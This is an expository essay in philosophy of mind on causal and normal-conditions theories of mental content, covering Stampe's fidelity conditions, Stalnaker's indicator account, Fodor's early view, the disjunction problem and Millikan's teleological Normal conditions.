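# Normal and ideal conditions accounts of content, and in-distribution inputs as normal conditions

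## Why a causal account of meaning needs to make room for error

Normal conditions accounts of content are theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes an internal state mean one thing rather than another. On these accounts, a state means whatever would cause it, or vary along with it, when conditions are normal, and false states arise when conditions are not normal. The philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed the first such account in 1977. It starts from the simpler idea that a state means whatever causes it, which is attractive but leaves no way for a state to be false.

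The content of a state is what it represents as being the case, and so what would make it true or false. Ryder's (2009) survey *Problems of representation II* gives the example of a man thinking that the sun is bright. The content of his judgement is that the sun is bright, and a hope or a French sentence could have the same content. His judgement is presumably a state of his brain, and Ryder asks which scientifically accessible facts give that state its content.

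Suppose a certain type of brain state, D, usually occurs in a person because there is a dog in front of her, but occasionally a fox causes it in dim light. Most people would say that D means *dog*, and that she has made a mistake when a fox causes it. A theory of content can conflict with some of these intuitions, but not with all of them. Ryder compares a theory on which people are radically wrong about what their own thoughts mean to a theory on which nothing anyone ever called water is water. Without a very good explanation of the error, such a theory is no longer about its original subject.

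### Natural meaning and content that can be false

The word "means" covers two relations, and only one of them allows for mistakes. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, separated them by asking what a speaker can go on to say without contradiction. A speaker can't say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles", because if the patient did not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. But a passenger can say that three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full, and then add that the bus is not full and that the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural.

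In the natural sense of "means", smoke means fire only if there is a fire. Natural meaning therefore cannot be false, so it cannot fully account for D's content. When the fox sets off D, no dog is present, so D does not naturally mean that there is one. Yet the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. Her thought is false, so it must have a content that does not depend on a dog being there. A state misrepresents when its content is false on a given occasion.

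On Grice's account of nonnatural meaning, roughly, someone means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. This may be right about bus bells, whose meaning it explains by appeal to the minds of the people who use them. But it doesn't help with D, because an intention is itself a state with content. Ryder notes the same limit with a thermometer. One can say that the column of alcohol represents the temperature because people read it that way, but if every state got its content from a reader's states, the explanation would never end. Some states must have content without anyone interpreting them, and thoughts are the obvious candidates.

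### The naturalistic demand

What would count as explaining the content of a thought? Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, gave the requirement a form that much of the later literature accepts. (The title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where much of the early work on causal theories went on.) A theory should supply something of this shape:

"R represents S" is true if and only if C.

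Here R is the representing state, S is the state of affairs it represents, and C is a naturalistic condition, meaning one stated without semantic or intentional terms such as "true", "refers", "believes" and "intends". The reason for excluding these terms is clear from "D represents dogs because D refers to dogs", which explains nothing because it only replaces one word for content with another.

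Fodor presents this as a minimum. He concedes that nobody has a general test for which expressions count as semantic or intentional, but thinks intuition is good enough for the cases he discusses. The "if and only if" is also stronger than most theories in the area attempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that Stampe, Fodor and Fred Dretske all stated their theories as sufficient conditions. Each tried to describe one way for a state to come to mean *dog*, and left open whether there are others.

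Not everyone accepts that content needs a naturalistic theory. The usual argument for one is that "being about something" will never be among the basic properties in physics, so if content is real, it must consist in, or at least depend on, properties that are. Boghossian (1991), in *Naturalizing Content*, replies that this begs the question, since it is not obvious why a property must depend on physical properties to be real. But Boghossian also explains how a naturalistic theory would help. If physical facts do determine what people think, then some arrangement of molecules guarantees that a person believes Lully was a better composer than Purcell, and it is currently a mystery why. A naturalistic theory would remove some of the mystery by identifying a plainly physical condition that we could recognize as sufficient for the belief.

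### The simple causal account

Fodor knew of only two kinds of naturalistic theory of content, one based on resemblance and the other on causation. He thought that resemblance was certainly wrong. A dog resembles its portrait just as the portrait resembles the dog, but the dog does not represent the portrait. Resemblance also cannot explain why a thought is about one dog and not its identical littermate. Causation does better on both counts. It runs in one direction, and there is a fact about which of two identical dogs caused a given thought. It is also a relation that no naturalist can object to.

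On the simplest causal theory, a state means whatever causes it. Boghossian's "basic formula" is that occurrences of a symbol express a property P if it is a law that things with P cause those occurrences. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, discusses nearly the same theory under Fodor's name for it, the crude causal theory. Each occurrence of a state stands for its cause, and the type of state expresses the property whose instances reliably cause it. For example, a state D means *dog* because dogs cause D.

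Fodor's objection starts from a single occurrence. The truth condition of a state is the state of affairs that would make it true. Suppose that S is the truth condition of R because S caused R. Only something that actually happens can cause anything, so if S caused R, then S obtains. But a state whose truth condition obtains is true. It follows that R gets a truth condition only on occasions when R is true. (A picture may resemble a unicorn even though there are none, which is one thing to be said for resemblance.)

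The account still fails if we read it, more naturally, as a claim about types rather than single occurrences. On this reading, a defender might say that dogs in general cause D and that the fox is an exception.

1. A fox in dim light causes an occurrence of D.
2. If D means *dog*, this occurrence is false, since a fox is not a dog.
3. According to the simple account, D means whatever causes D.
4. Foxes in dim light are among the things that cause D, so they are among the things D applies to.
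5. D therefore means *dog or fox*.
6. A fox is a dog or a fox, so this occurrence of D is true after all.

Step 6 contradicts step 2, and the simple account gives no reason to keep step 2. The argument isn't specific to foxes. If a wolf or a stuffed toy can set D off, then D's meaning includes wolves or stuffed toys too. Every apparent mistake is then evidence that someone has misdescribed what D means, and under the correct description it is no longer a mistake.

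### The disjunction problem

*Dog or fox* is a disjunction, and the problem of saying why D means *dog* and not *dog or fox* is called the disjunction problem. Fodor's 1984 paper gave it its best-known form. The problem is just as bad for theories that appeal to covariation, a lawful or statistical dependence between a type of state and a type of worldly condition, as for those that speak of causes. Suppose that of every hundred occurrences of D, dogs cause 95 and foxes cause 5. Then

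P(dog | D) = 0.95, while P(dog or fox | D) = 1.

If D means whatever it correlates with best, it means the disjunction. The strict notion of information that Dretske used in 1981 rules out *dog* entirely. On that notion, D carries the information that a dog is present only if the probability of a dog, given D, is exactly 1, and D sometimes occurs when no dog is present.

Cummins argues that a causal account cannot exclude foxes from D's content on the grounds that they do not cause D *reliably*. First, reliability depends on how finely one describes the situation. Most foxes do not cause D, but a fox at this distance, at this angle and in this light may do so every time. Second, people can be wrong systematically. Someone who had never heard of foxes might take every one she saw for a dog, and she would still be wrong each time.

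Another response is to relax the standard and let D mean the one kind of thing it correlates with most highly, ignoring the occasional fox. Ryder doubts that anyone can pick out that kind of thing without assuming in advance what D means. D correlates best with circumstances like *dog at close range in good light*, which is too narrow to be what D means. If the required correlation is lowered, the things that cause mistakes start to count as part of D's meaning again. The same cut-off also won't work for every state, because some things are much harder to judge than others (Ryder contrasts temperature with anger). To set the right cut-off for D, a theorist would first have to know that D is about dogs, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

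A system can also make errors that don't weaken the correlation between its states and the world. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Use and usability*. A person puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. Yet her visual states depend on the scene before her just as closely as they would without the glasses, so someone who knew only how much information those states carry could not tell that anything had gone wrong. The same problem arises for trained machine-learning models, because researchers interpret the models' internal states as representing things in the world. As Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, correlation alone cannot settle what such a state represents.

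A theory also has to set aside causes of D other than those that lead to mistakes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several. Hearing the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can cause D when no dog is present, and thinking of dogs in response is not an error. A drug or an electrode might also cause D. And whenever someone does see a dog, the dog causes D by way of a pattern of light on her retina. Whether the lighting is good or bad, that pattern is as much a cause of D as the dog is, so a theory also has to explain why D is about the dog and not about the state of her own eyes.

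The simple account can also make D's meaning too narrow, because many dogs never cause D in anyone. If D means only what actually causes it, it might mean *dog that she has noticed*, or *brown dog* if she has only ever met brown ones. Cummins thinks this is why causal theorists tend to say that any dog *would* cause D if it had a fair chance. They then have to explain what a fair chance is.

According to Boghossian, a solution must identify some property M, specifiable without semantic or intentional terms, that a cause of D has if and only if D is true of it. Dogs would have M and foxes would not, so a fox could cause a false occurrence of D. Philosophers have looked for M in the functions that states acquire through natural selection or learning, and in the way some causal laws depend on others. According to the encyclopedia, no proposal has won general agreement, and a recurring worry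 about all of them is that they presuppose the content they are meant to explain.

A normal-conditions clause is meant to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not, based on the circumstances in which each operates. If only causes that operate in good light and at close range count, then dogs fix what D means, and the fox in dim light causes a false occurrence of D.

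## Stampe's fidelity conditions and later optimal-conditions accounts

Stampe introduced his normal-conditions clause in the 1977 paper *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation*. He started from the picture theory of meaning in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, on which a representation shares a structure with what it represents. But sharing a structure is symmetric, like resemblance, and representation is not. Stampe thought the theory lacked causation, so he kept the shared structure and also required that the thing represented cause the representation.

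The simple causal account did not allow for misrepresentation. Stampe's theory does, by using causation twice. The actual cause of a representation determines which thing it represents, but what it represents that thing *as* depends on what would have caused it under the right conditions.

### The thing represented

Suppose that Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and that a photograph of one looks exactly like a photograph of the other, so the image alone doesn't determine which twin it is of. According to Stampe, a photograph is of Judy because Judy caused it and Trudy did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a photograph can be of Judy even if it doesn't look much like her. The causal relation in Stampe's account holds between particular things, and the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrast this with Fodor's later theory, which concerns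 lawful connections between properties.

Stampe used a similar case to argue against another idea, that a representation is of whatever we can learn about from it. If a photocopier makes several copies of a letter, we can learn from any copy what is on the others, but each is a copy only of the original. In Fodor's version, someone who knows that Chairman Mao has a double can learn from a portrait of Mao that the double is bald, yet the portrait is not of the double.

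In an earlier paper, *Show and Tell* (1975), Stampe said that an object represents or misrepresents a situation only if someone could come to know the situation from it if it were faithful. Fodor objects that this gets the explanation backwards, and that we can learn about Mao from a faithful portrait because it is a portrait of Mao. He also asks what the 1975 condition implies that "Tom is Armenian" represents when Tom is Swiss. The best answer he can find is Tom's nationality, because that is what we could learn from the sentence if it were faithful. But "Tom is Dutch" and "Tom is Norwegian" represent Tom's nationality too, so someone could know what all three sentences represent, in this sense, without knowing what would make any of them true.

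This is a fair complaint about the 1975 condition taken alone. In the 1977 theory, Tom's nationality would be the object of the sentence, and a further condition gives its content. Stampe mostly had in mind objects that can take different values. In later correspondence he listed the temperature, the age of a tree and the price of beans. Each value tends to cause a different state in whatever represents the object. Older trees have more rings, and warmer air makes a longer column in a thermometer. Stampe took this shared structure from the picture theory and added a causal direction. Treating the object as something that varies also removes an obstacle to misrepresentation. If the object of some tree rings were *the tree's being 12 years old*, they could represent it only if the tree were 12. But the object is the tree's age, which every tree has.

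### Fidelity conditions

Stampe calls the properties that a representation attributes to its object its *expressed* properties. They are the properties the object would have if the representation were accurate. "Accurate" is a semantic term, however, so a naturalistic theory has to replace it. Stampe's replacement is a claim about how representations come about. Fidelity conditions are conditions on the process that produces a representation, such that if they held, the state of affairs that it represents as obtaining would cause it. We can then state the content of a representation R as follows:

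R represents S as being the case if S is the state of affairs that would cause R if the fidelity conditions held.

Nothing here requires that S actually cause R, or that S obtain at all.

Stampe illustrates this with tree rings. A tree normally adds one ring a year, but in a bad enough drought it may add none. A 13-year-old tree that added no ring in one drought year has 12 rings. Its years of growth produced the rings, so the rings represent its age. To find out which age they represent, we ask what age would have caused a tree to have 12 rings if the weather had been normal every year. The answer is 12, so the rings falsely represent the tree as 12 years old.

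It is easy to ask about the wrong counterfactual here. If the weather had been normal throughout this tree's life, it would have had 13 rings, and they would have represented its age correctly. But that tells us the content of 13 rings. To find the content of 12 rings, we have to hold the number of rings fixed and let the age vary. Let *r* be the number of rings, *a* the tree's age in years and *d* the number of drought years. Then

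r = a − d.

The actual tree has 12 rings but is 13 years old, so *d* is 1. Under the fidelity conditions, *d* is 0 and *r* = *a*, so 12 rings represent an age of 12 however old the tree really is.

The equation also shows why the theory needs these conditions. A tree with 12 rings could be 12 years old and have lived through no droughts, 13 years old with one drought, 14 with two, and so on. If all of these possible causes fixed the content of the rings, the rings would mean that the tree had one of these combinations of age and droughts. They would then always be right, which is the disjunction problem again.

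A thermometer works in the same way. Suppose one reads 70 when the temperature is 60, because its tube has slipped ten degrees against the scale. The air temperature still moves the column, so the reading represents the air temperature. If the tube were in its proper place, only a temperature of 70 would produce a reading of 70. The reading therefore represents the temperature as 70, which is false.

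The theory also applies to D, the brain state that dogs usually cause and that a fox causes in dim light. The fox caused D this time, so D represents the fox. In good light and at close range, a dog would have caused D, so D represents the fox as a dog. The person has therefore taken the fox for a dog, which is how most people would describe her mistake. A theory that assigned D only the content *there is a dog here* would also count her as wrong, but it would leave out that she is wrong about the fox.

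When the conditions hold, the representation depends on its object closely enough to be a source of knowledge. The tree would not have had 12 rings unless it were 12 years old, so someone who counts them can tell its age. Stampe took this idea from Dretske's 1971 theory of knowledge, on which a reason for a belief is conclusive if the reason would not have been available unless the belief were true.

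Stampe meant the theory to cover language as well as tree rings. The fidelity conditions for an utterance include the speaker knowing the language and not intending to deceive anyone. These conditions involve knowledge and intention, so they could belong to a theory of language that takes thoughts for granted, but not to a naturalistic theory of thought.

### Normal weather and good functioning

For living systems, language, and anything else that has a purpose, Stampe wants to identify fidelity conditions with "certain conditions of well functioning, of a functional system". In a passage that Fodor quotes, he doubts that "statistical normality" will get us far in these cases. The normal climatic conditions in his tree example suggest that fidelity conditions are simply the usual ones, but he did not think this would work in general.

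Stampe's doubt seems right. In a population where most people are short-sighted and nobody has glasses, foxes at a moderate distance would regularly cause D in ordinary circumstances. If fidelity conditions were the usual conditions, foxes would be part of what D means for these people. It is much more natural to say that their eyes don't work well and that they often mistake foxes for dogs.

The tree example raises a similar difficulty. If the tree grows in a valley that has a drought every third year, it usually adds two rings every three years. Under those conditions, a tree with 12 rings is 18 years old. Whether its 12 rings misrepresent its age would then depend on whether "normal" means normal for that valley or normal for trees in general. Appealing to good functioning doesn't obviously help, because tree rings don't seem to have a function. Fodor asks on what grounds Stampe counts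 droughts and ring-making insects as abnormal.

When a system has a function, Stampe attributes that function to the device that produces the representations, not to the representations themselves. A thermometer reading of 43.7 has content even if the thermometer has never given that reading before, because the instrument's function is to register temperature and, when it is working well, a temperature of 43.7 would produce that reading. The same goes for thoughts, many of which a person has only once. Because a new belief state has no past causes, Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language*, doubts that a theory could find a belief's content among the past causes of that very state. A theory based on what *would* cause the state does not need past causes.

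Surveys often separate causal theories of content from teleological ones, which rely on what a thing is for, and classify Stampe's as causal. In later correspondence he objected to such taxonomies. He had said both in 1977 and in a 1990 paper that specifying the fidelity conditions seems to require mentioning the function of the devices that generate representations. He was right to object, because although causation determines the object of a representation and connects it to its content, we often can't say which causes count without appealing to the device's function.

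### Stalnaker's indicator account

Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984) contains a similar account of belief. Stanley, in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*, quotes its central definition, which we can set out in two parts. A person believes that P because she is in a state such that, under optimal conditions,

1. she is in that state only if P, and
2. she is in that state because P, or because of something that entails P.

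Stalnaker calls this relation between a state and a proposition *indication*. The last clause of the definition is there because the causes of a belief are usually more specific than its content. A poodle might cause someone to believe that there is a dog in the garden. Her belief is not about poodles, but the presence of a poodle entails the presence of a dog.

Belief requires more than indication. A shiny bald head indicates features of its surroundings by reflecting them, but the state of the head is not a belief. Stalnaker therefore adds that someone who believes that P must also be inclined to act in ways that would get her what she wants if P and her other beliefs were true.

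In a passage that Speaks quotes, Stalnaker argues that dispositions to act could not fix content by themselves, without any appeal to optimal conditions. Mary is angry with her neighbour Fred and plays her cello badly at three in the morning, because she wants him to suffer and believes that the noise will make him suffer. Suppose someone proposed the perverse hypothesis that all these beliefs and desires are about someone called Albert. It predicts the same behaviour and preserves the connections among her states, but Fred, not Albert, has been affecting those states, which rules the hypothesis out. Stalnaker holds that beliefs have determinate content because of their causal connections with the world, and that they are beliefs because of their connection, through desire, with action.

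*Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (Stalnaker 1990) restates the account in terms of information. A state carries the information that P if the fact that P caused it and it would not have occurred if P had not been the case. It *represents* that P if and only if it would carry the information that P under normal conditions. These include conditions in the environment and inside the system, so dim light and damaged eyes both count as abnormal. Stalnaker says that exactly which conditions are normal is an empirical question, and that answering it is part of explaining what a given kind of organism can and cannot do.

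In one of Stalnaker's examples, the normal conditions for a belief extend to the truthfulness of other speakers. Someone hears that Balzac was married in Berdichev, a town she has never heard of, and accepts it. Stalnaker thinks she then has a belief about Berdichev itself, not only about a place with that name. Under normal conditions, what people say is true, and she would not have accepted the statement if nobody had made it. This is a plausible account of how we learn from others, but it uses the word "true", so it can only apply to beliefs that depend on a language whose meaning we have explained in some other way.

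### Fodor's early account

Fodor defended an optimal-conditions theory in "Psychosemantics, or: Where Do Truth Conditions Come From?" The paper circulated for some years before it appeared in print, and Stampe (1986), in *Verificationism and a causal account of meaning*, cites it as a typescript. Fodor holds that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a sentence in a "language of thought", a system of symbols in the brain, so he needed to explain what gives such a sentence its truth condition.

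In his 1984 paper, Fodor writes that his own account, Stampe's and Dretske's all made a symbol's content depend on what is necessary and sufficient to cause it in normal circumstances. Dretske's version relied on the period in which a person learns a concept. Fodor adds that circumstances are normal when the mechanisms that produce beliefs are performing their function. If a mechanism's function is to produce a symbol R when, and only when, S is the case, then R has S as its truth condition, and an occurrence of R can be false only if something went wrong in producing it.

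It follows that anyone whose beliefs form under optimal circumstances has only true beliefs. Fodor recognizes that this is very close to verificationism, the doctrine that truth is what we would believe in the best possible position to judge. Verificationism had a bad reputation, partly because idealists had used it to argue that the world depends on our minds. Fodor replies that any reductive naturalistic theory of content has to hold that there are circumstances, describable without semantic terms, in which beliefs must be true. The verificationist adds only that these circumstances are epistemic, such as unrestricted access to the evidence. Fodor also denies that idealism follows, because even under optimal circumstances a belief is true because the world is as the belief represents it. He concludes that we should accept this verificationism if a workable theory requires it.

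By 1987, in a book also called *Psychosemantics*, Fodor had replaced the optimal-conditions account with a theory on which foxes cause D only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Boghossian reports Fodor's later reason for rejecting every theory of the earlier kind. They all assume what Boghossian calls a type 1 situation, in which only the things a symbol refers to can cause that symbol to occur. But someone thinking about horses may go on to think about cows, even though no cow caused the second thought and nothing is wrong with her or her surroundings.

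### A common schema

All these accounts are versions of one schema, in which R is a type of state, S is a state of affairs and N stands for the normal conditions:

R has the content S if, were N to hold, R would stand in relation C to S.

They differ over N, over C, and over whether the actual causes of R matter as well.

| Account | Normal conditions (N) | Relation between R and S under N (C) | Role of actual causes |
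|---|---|---|---|
| Stampe, 1977 | Fidelity conditions; in living systems, good functioning of the device that produces R | S would cause R | They fix which thing R represents |
| Stalnaker, 1984 | Optimal conditions | R would occur only if S, and because of S or something that entails S | None in the definition |
| Stalnaker, 1990 | Normal conditions in the environment and in the system's internal workings | S would cause R, and R would not occur without S | None in the definition |
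| Fodor, early account | Circumstances in which the cognitive mechanisms do what they are for | S would be necessary and sufficient to cause R | None, except through whatever gives the mechanisms their function |

On Stalnaker's 1990 definition, R has the content S if and only if it carries the information that S under normal conditions. This does not require R to occur whenever S obtains. Fodor's early account does, which is a much stronger requirement. Take the belief that there is a dog in the garden. On Stalnaker's account, a person in optimal conditions has this belief only if there is a dog in the garden, so she never holds it falsely. On Fodor's, she must also have the belief whenever there is a dog in the garden, even if it is asleep under a hedge. Speaks points out that if we apply this to all of a person's beliefs, she has to be omniscient in optimal conditions and not merely infallible.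 He finds it hard to imagine conditions that would make anyone omniscient, and thinks the stronger requirement is plausible only for the elements from which thoughts are built, such as a symbol for dogs.

Stampe's theory and Stalnaker's give different results when the connection between a representation and its object has broken completely, because only Stampe's depends on actual causes. Suppose that a thermometer's column jammed at 70 last summer and hasn't moved since, so today's temperature has no effect on the reading. On Stampe's theory, taken strictly, the reading does not represent today's temperature, and perhaps represents last summer's. Stalnaker's definition depends only on what the reading would indicate if the instrument were working normally, so the jammed thermometer represents today's temperature as 70. Most people would probably agree with Stalnaker. Stampe's theory does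 better with the photographs of the twins, because either Judy or Trudy could cause such a photograph under normal conditions, so normal conditions alone don't determine which twin it represents.

Speaks objects to Stalnaker's version because of how it uses the word "because". Suppose that under optimal conditions a person is in state D because there is a dog in front of her. The optimal conditions are part of the explanation too, since she might not have been in D if she had been drugged or half blind. So she is also in D because there is a dog in front of her *and* conditions are optimal. By Stalnaker's definition, she believes this whole conjunction, and since it entails each of its parts, she also believes that conditions are optimal. Anyone who believes anything would then believe this, which is absurd, because people often have beliefs while suspecting that their circumstances are poor.

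Stalnaker could reply that the optimal conditions are only the background to the explanation, and bar them from being part of any content. According to Speaks, this excludes too much. One optimal condition is that the person's eyes are working properly, and she may well believe that they are, but this restriction would make that belief impossible. Stampe's theory avoids the problem in its original form, since the content of a thermometer reading has to be some value of the temperature, and *conditions are optimal* is not a temperature. But the position of the tube against the scale also affects the reading, so Stampe still has to explain why the reading represents only the temperature and not also the position of the tube.

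Speaks also considers a person who believes that she is *not* in optimal conditions. On Stalnaker's account, she must be in a state that, under optimal conditions, she would be in only because conditions are not optimal. That is a contradiction, so no state could have this content, although the belief is common and often true. Stalnaker might answer that different states have different optimal conditions. Good light matters for recognizing dogs, for example, but a person doesn't need it to tell that it is dark. This would let her believe that the light is bad, but each type of state would need its own list of conditions. Speaks notes that these lists must be assigned to states by their physical description, not by what they are about, or the account would be circular.

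## Whether normal conditions can be specified without presupposing content

A list of the optimal conditions for recognizing dogs might include good light, a short distance and healthy eyes. None of these items mentions truth or meaning. But the obvious reason to include good light and not moonlight is that people mistake foxes for dogs by moonlight. Calling this a mistake assumes that D, the brain state that dogs usually cause, means *dog*, which is what the list was supposed to help explain.

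### Two kinds of circularity

Critics who say that normal conditions presuppose content may be making either of two objections, and a reply to one often leaves the other unanswered.

A definition is *definitionally circular* if it describes the normal conditions in terms of content, either openly or through some other word that we can only explain in terms of content. The plainest example would be:

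R has the content S if S would cause R in conditions where R is never false.

To apply this, we would have to know in which conditions R is never false, and that requires knowing R's content.

A definition is *explanatorily circular* if it uses no semantic terms, but the conditions it describes produce a match between R and S only because states of the system already have content. Suppose someone's normal conditions for D include a pattern of connections between neurons, which she describes in purely anatomical terms. If the pattern matters only because it stores the information that dogs bark and foxes have bushy tails, her definition relies on content without mentioning it.

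Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, requires that optimal conditions exclude error and that we can specify them without semantic or intentional terms. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, the first with "conditions in which nobody makes mistakes" and the second with a description like "in daylight". Boghossian thinks nothing could meet both, because indefinitely many background beliefs can lead someone into a mistake. Particular proposals often fail for simpler reasons. A proposal that met both requirements could still be explanatorily circular, because the requirements concern what the conditions guarantee and how we describe them, not why the conditions exclude error.

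### Conditions that are usual

The simplest proposal is that conditions are normal if they are usual. A theorist can count how often something happens without using semantic terms. She also doesn't need to know how the mechanism that produces D works, so she doesn't rely on the content of any other state. The proposal therefore avoids both kinds of circularity, but it often assigns the wrong content, especially to alarms.

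The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a population of rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. Call this state A, and suppose that what sets it off is a rustle in the grass, which might come from a dog or from the wind. Let *p* be the probability that a rustle comes from a dog, *c* the cost of freezing once (the rabbit loses some time for feeding), and *L* the loss that freezing prevents when there is a dog. On average, the rabbit does better by freezing if

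pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L.

If the loss *L* from not freezing when there is a dog is a hundred times the loss *c* from freezing, the rabbit should freeze whenever the chance of a dog is above 1%. If dogs make 4 of every 100 rustles and the wind makes the other 96, freezing at every rustle loses 100*c* and saves 4*L*, which is 400*c*. The rabbit is much better off with this alarm than without it, even though there is no dog 96% of the time.

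In the usual conditions, then, the wind causes A. If usual conditions fix content, A means something like *wind*, or at best *wind or dog*, and is almost never false. It seems much more natural to say that A is an alarm about dogs and that most of its occurrences are false alarms. We would say the same of a smoke detector that mostly goes off when someone burns toast.

A defender can reply that we should look at the rabbit's surroundings over its whole life, not only at the occasions on which A occurs. If the air is calm most of the time, and only dogs rustle the grass in calm air, then the usual conditions are calm and A means *dog*. This version of the proposal is better, and it works for this rabbit. It fails for a rabbit with the same brain on a windy hillside, whose alarm would then mean something different. So the defender has to say whether to count over one rabbit, one hillside or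 the whole species, and over what period. If she chooses the population in which A turns out to mean *dog*, she has used A's content to choose the conditions, and her definition is circular. If she chooses, say, the places where rabbits evolved, she presumably has a reason for choosing them, and that reason, rather than frequency, explains why the conditions there count as normal.

Counting people instead of occasions leads to a similar problem. Boghossian discusses a view, once defended by the philosopher Crispin Wright, that someone uses a word correctly if her use agrees with what her community is disposed to say. Boghossian points out that many mistakes are systematic. On a dark night, a cow that looks enough like a horse would fool 17,000 people as easily as one, because bad light and good disguises affect people with similar eyes and brains in much the same way. The community is therefore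 disposed to call such cows "horse", and on this view the word means *horse or cow*.

### Conditions in which a device does what it is for

Stampe had already doubted that frequency would be enough for living systems and appealed to good functioning instead. Fodor noticed that everyone who introduced normal conditions, himself included, used examples of things that have a purpose. One example is a voltmeter, which Dretske used often. Under normal conditions, which include uncorroded terminals, its reading varies with the voltage across its terminals. A reading of zero means that there is no voltage, not that either there is no voltage or the terminals are corroded, although corrosion can produce the same reading.

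We are confident about this because we know what voltmeters are for. But an artefact is for something only because somebody intended it for that, and intentions have content. "The terminals are clean" contains no semantic terms, but clean terminals count as a normal condition only because of the designer's purpose. The description is therefore definitionally circular, though indirectly. This is not a problem for voltmeters, since nobody expects them to have content independently of people, but it would defeat the same account of a thought's content.

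Can we do without the purpose? Fodor's example here is a coin in his pocket, whose diameter depends on the temperature of the air and on the temperature of his body. If his body temperature stays fixed, the diameter varies with the air temperature. If the air temperature stays fixed, it varies with his body temperature. To see what this does to a normal-conditions account, suppose for simplicity that the coin always settles halfway between the two:

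coin temperature = (air temperature + body temperature) / 2.

One day the coin has the diameter it would have at 30°C. If a body temperature of 37°C is the normal condition, the diameter means that the air is at 23°C, a mild day. If an air temperature of 20°C is the normal condition, it means that his body is at 40°C, a high fever. Fodor sees no grounds for either choice. If we say instead that the coin represents the average of the two temperatures, it is always right, and we lose the possibility of error that normal conditions were meant to provide.

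The height of a column of mercury also depends on two things, temperature and atmospheric pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone could use the same tube as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. The column's physical dependencies are no clearer than the coin's, and it is clear which of the two the column measures only because somebody uses it to measure that one.

Fodor brings the same question to Stampe's tree. Ring-making insects, or borers, increase the number of rings, as droughts reduce it. If *b* is the number of rings that borers made, the earlier equation for a tree of age *a* with *d* drought years becomes

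r = a − d + b.

Stampe takes *d* and *b* to be zero in normal conditions, so that *r* gives the age. But a scientist who studies borers could just as well hold *a* and *d* fixed and treat the rings as a record of insect damage. Three quantities in the equation affect the number of rings, and Fodor asks what, apart from our interest in the ages of trees, makes one of them the content and the other two disturbances.

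Fodor also doubts that the borers' marks are tree rings. If the wind traced a line of Shelley's poetry in the sand, it would look like an English sentence, but it would not be a false sentence, because nobody wrote it. Perhaps the marks only look like rings in the same way. Stampe needs them to be rings, since otherwise they cannot misrepresent the tree's age. Fodor claims that there is no naturalistic test for whether something is an instance of a given type of representation, and that we judge the sand case by knowing that nobody intended to write anything. This seems too strong for trees, because a botanist can tell a layer of wood from insect damage without asking what rings are for. But the botanist's test does not help with droughts, because they change the number of real rings.

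Fodor concludes that our intuitions about which conditions are normal are secure only where our intuitions about purpose are. A defender of normal conditions could look for cases where something is normal although nothing has a purpose, but Fodor thinks this unpromising given the coin example. He prefers to look for purposes that do not depend on anyone's intentions. One result is that tree rings represent a tree's age only because people take an interest in it. Fodor accepts this because he thinks symbols in the brain are the primary representations, and everything else represents through the attitudes of the people who use it.

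The defender still has to say what purpose the mechanisms of thought have. She can't say that their purpose is to produce true beliefs, because "true" is a semantic term. She needs an account on which hearts, eyes and brains have purposes that depend only on ordinary causes.

### Millikan's Normal conditions

Ruth Millikan gave such an account, based on natural selection, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that helped explain their survival and reproduction. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" to distinguish it from "usual". Normal conditions are those we must mention to explain how earlier instances performed the trait's function. These conditions may be rare. Most sperm never come near an egg, but we cannot explain how any sperm fertilized one without mentioning that an egg was within reach.

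Millikan gets from functions to content by considering how an organism uses a state. Martinez, in *A Mark of the Mental*, a review of Karen Neander's 2017 book of the same name, explains that such theories distinguish the device that produces a representation from the device that consumes, or uses, it. On Millikan's account, the consumer's function fixes the content. The consumer of A is whatever makes the rabbit freeze. An explanation of how freezing helped the rabbit's ancestors has to mention a nearby dog that would otherwise have noticed them. Freezing did nothing for them on windy days with no dog about. The presence of a dog is therefore a Normal condition for the use of A, and A means that there is a dog nearby. A can have this content even if 96 out of 100 occurrences are false.

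The conditions play different roles in Stampe's and Millikan's accounts. For Stampe, a representation's content is what would cause it if the fidelity conditions held. For Millikan, the content is itself one of the Normal conditions, the one that must hold for the representation's consumer to do its job the way it has in the past. The content doesn't have to cause the representation.

Millikan's account answers the charge of definitional circularity well. Natural selection requires only that animals vary, that some variants leave more offspring, and that the offspring inherit the difference, none of which involves content. The account also gives a sense in which a state *ought* to occur when there is a dog, not merely one in which it would. Boghossian holds that a theory of meaning has to capture this "ought", because a word's meaning settles how a speaker should use it. He thinks an independent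 notion of proper functioning could conceivably capture it.

For simple animals, the account also answers the charge of explanatory circularity. A dog rustles the grass, A occurs, the rabbit freezes and the dog walks past. We can explain each step without assuming that A is about anything. It is less clear that we can do this for a human belief, which usually affects what someone does only in combination with many other beliefs and desires. To explain why such beliefs helped our ancestors, we may have to mention what those other states were about. A defender could reply that each of those states has its own history of use, and that a long enough explanation in terms of neurons, movements and offspring would never have to mention content. This may be true in principle, but nobody has given such an explanation for a human belief.

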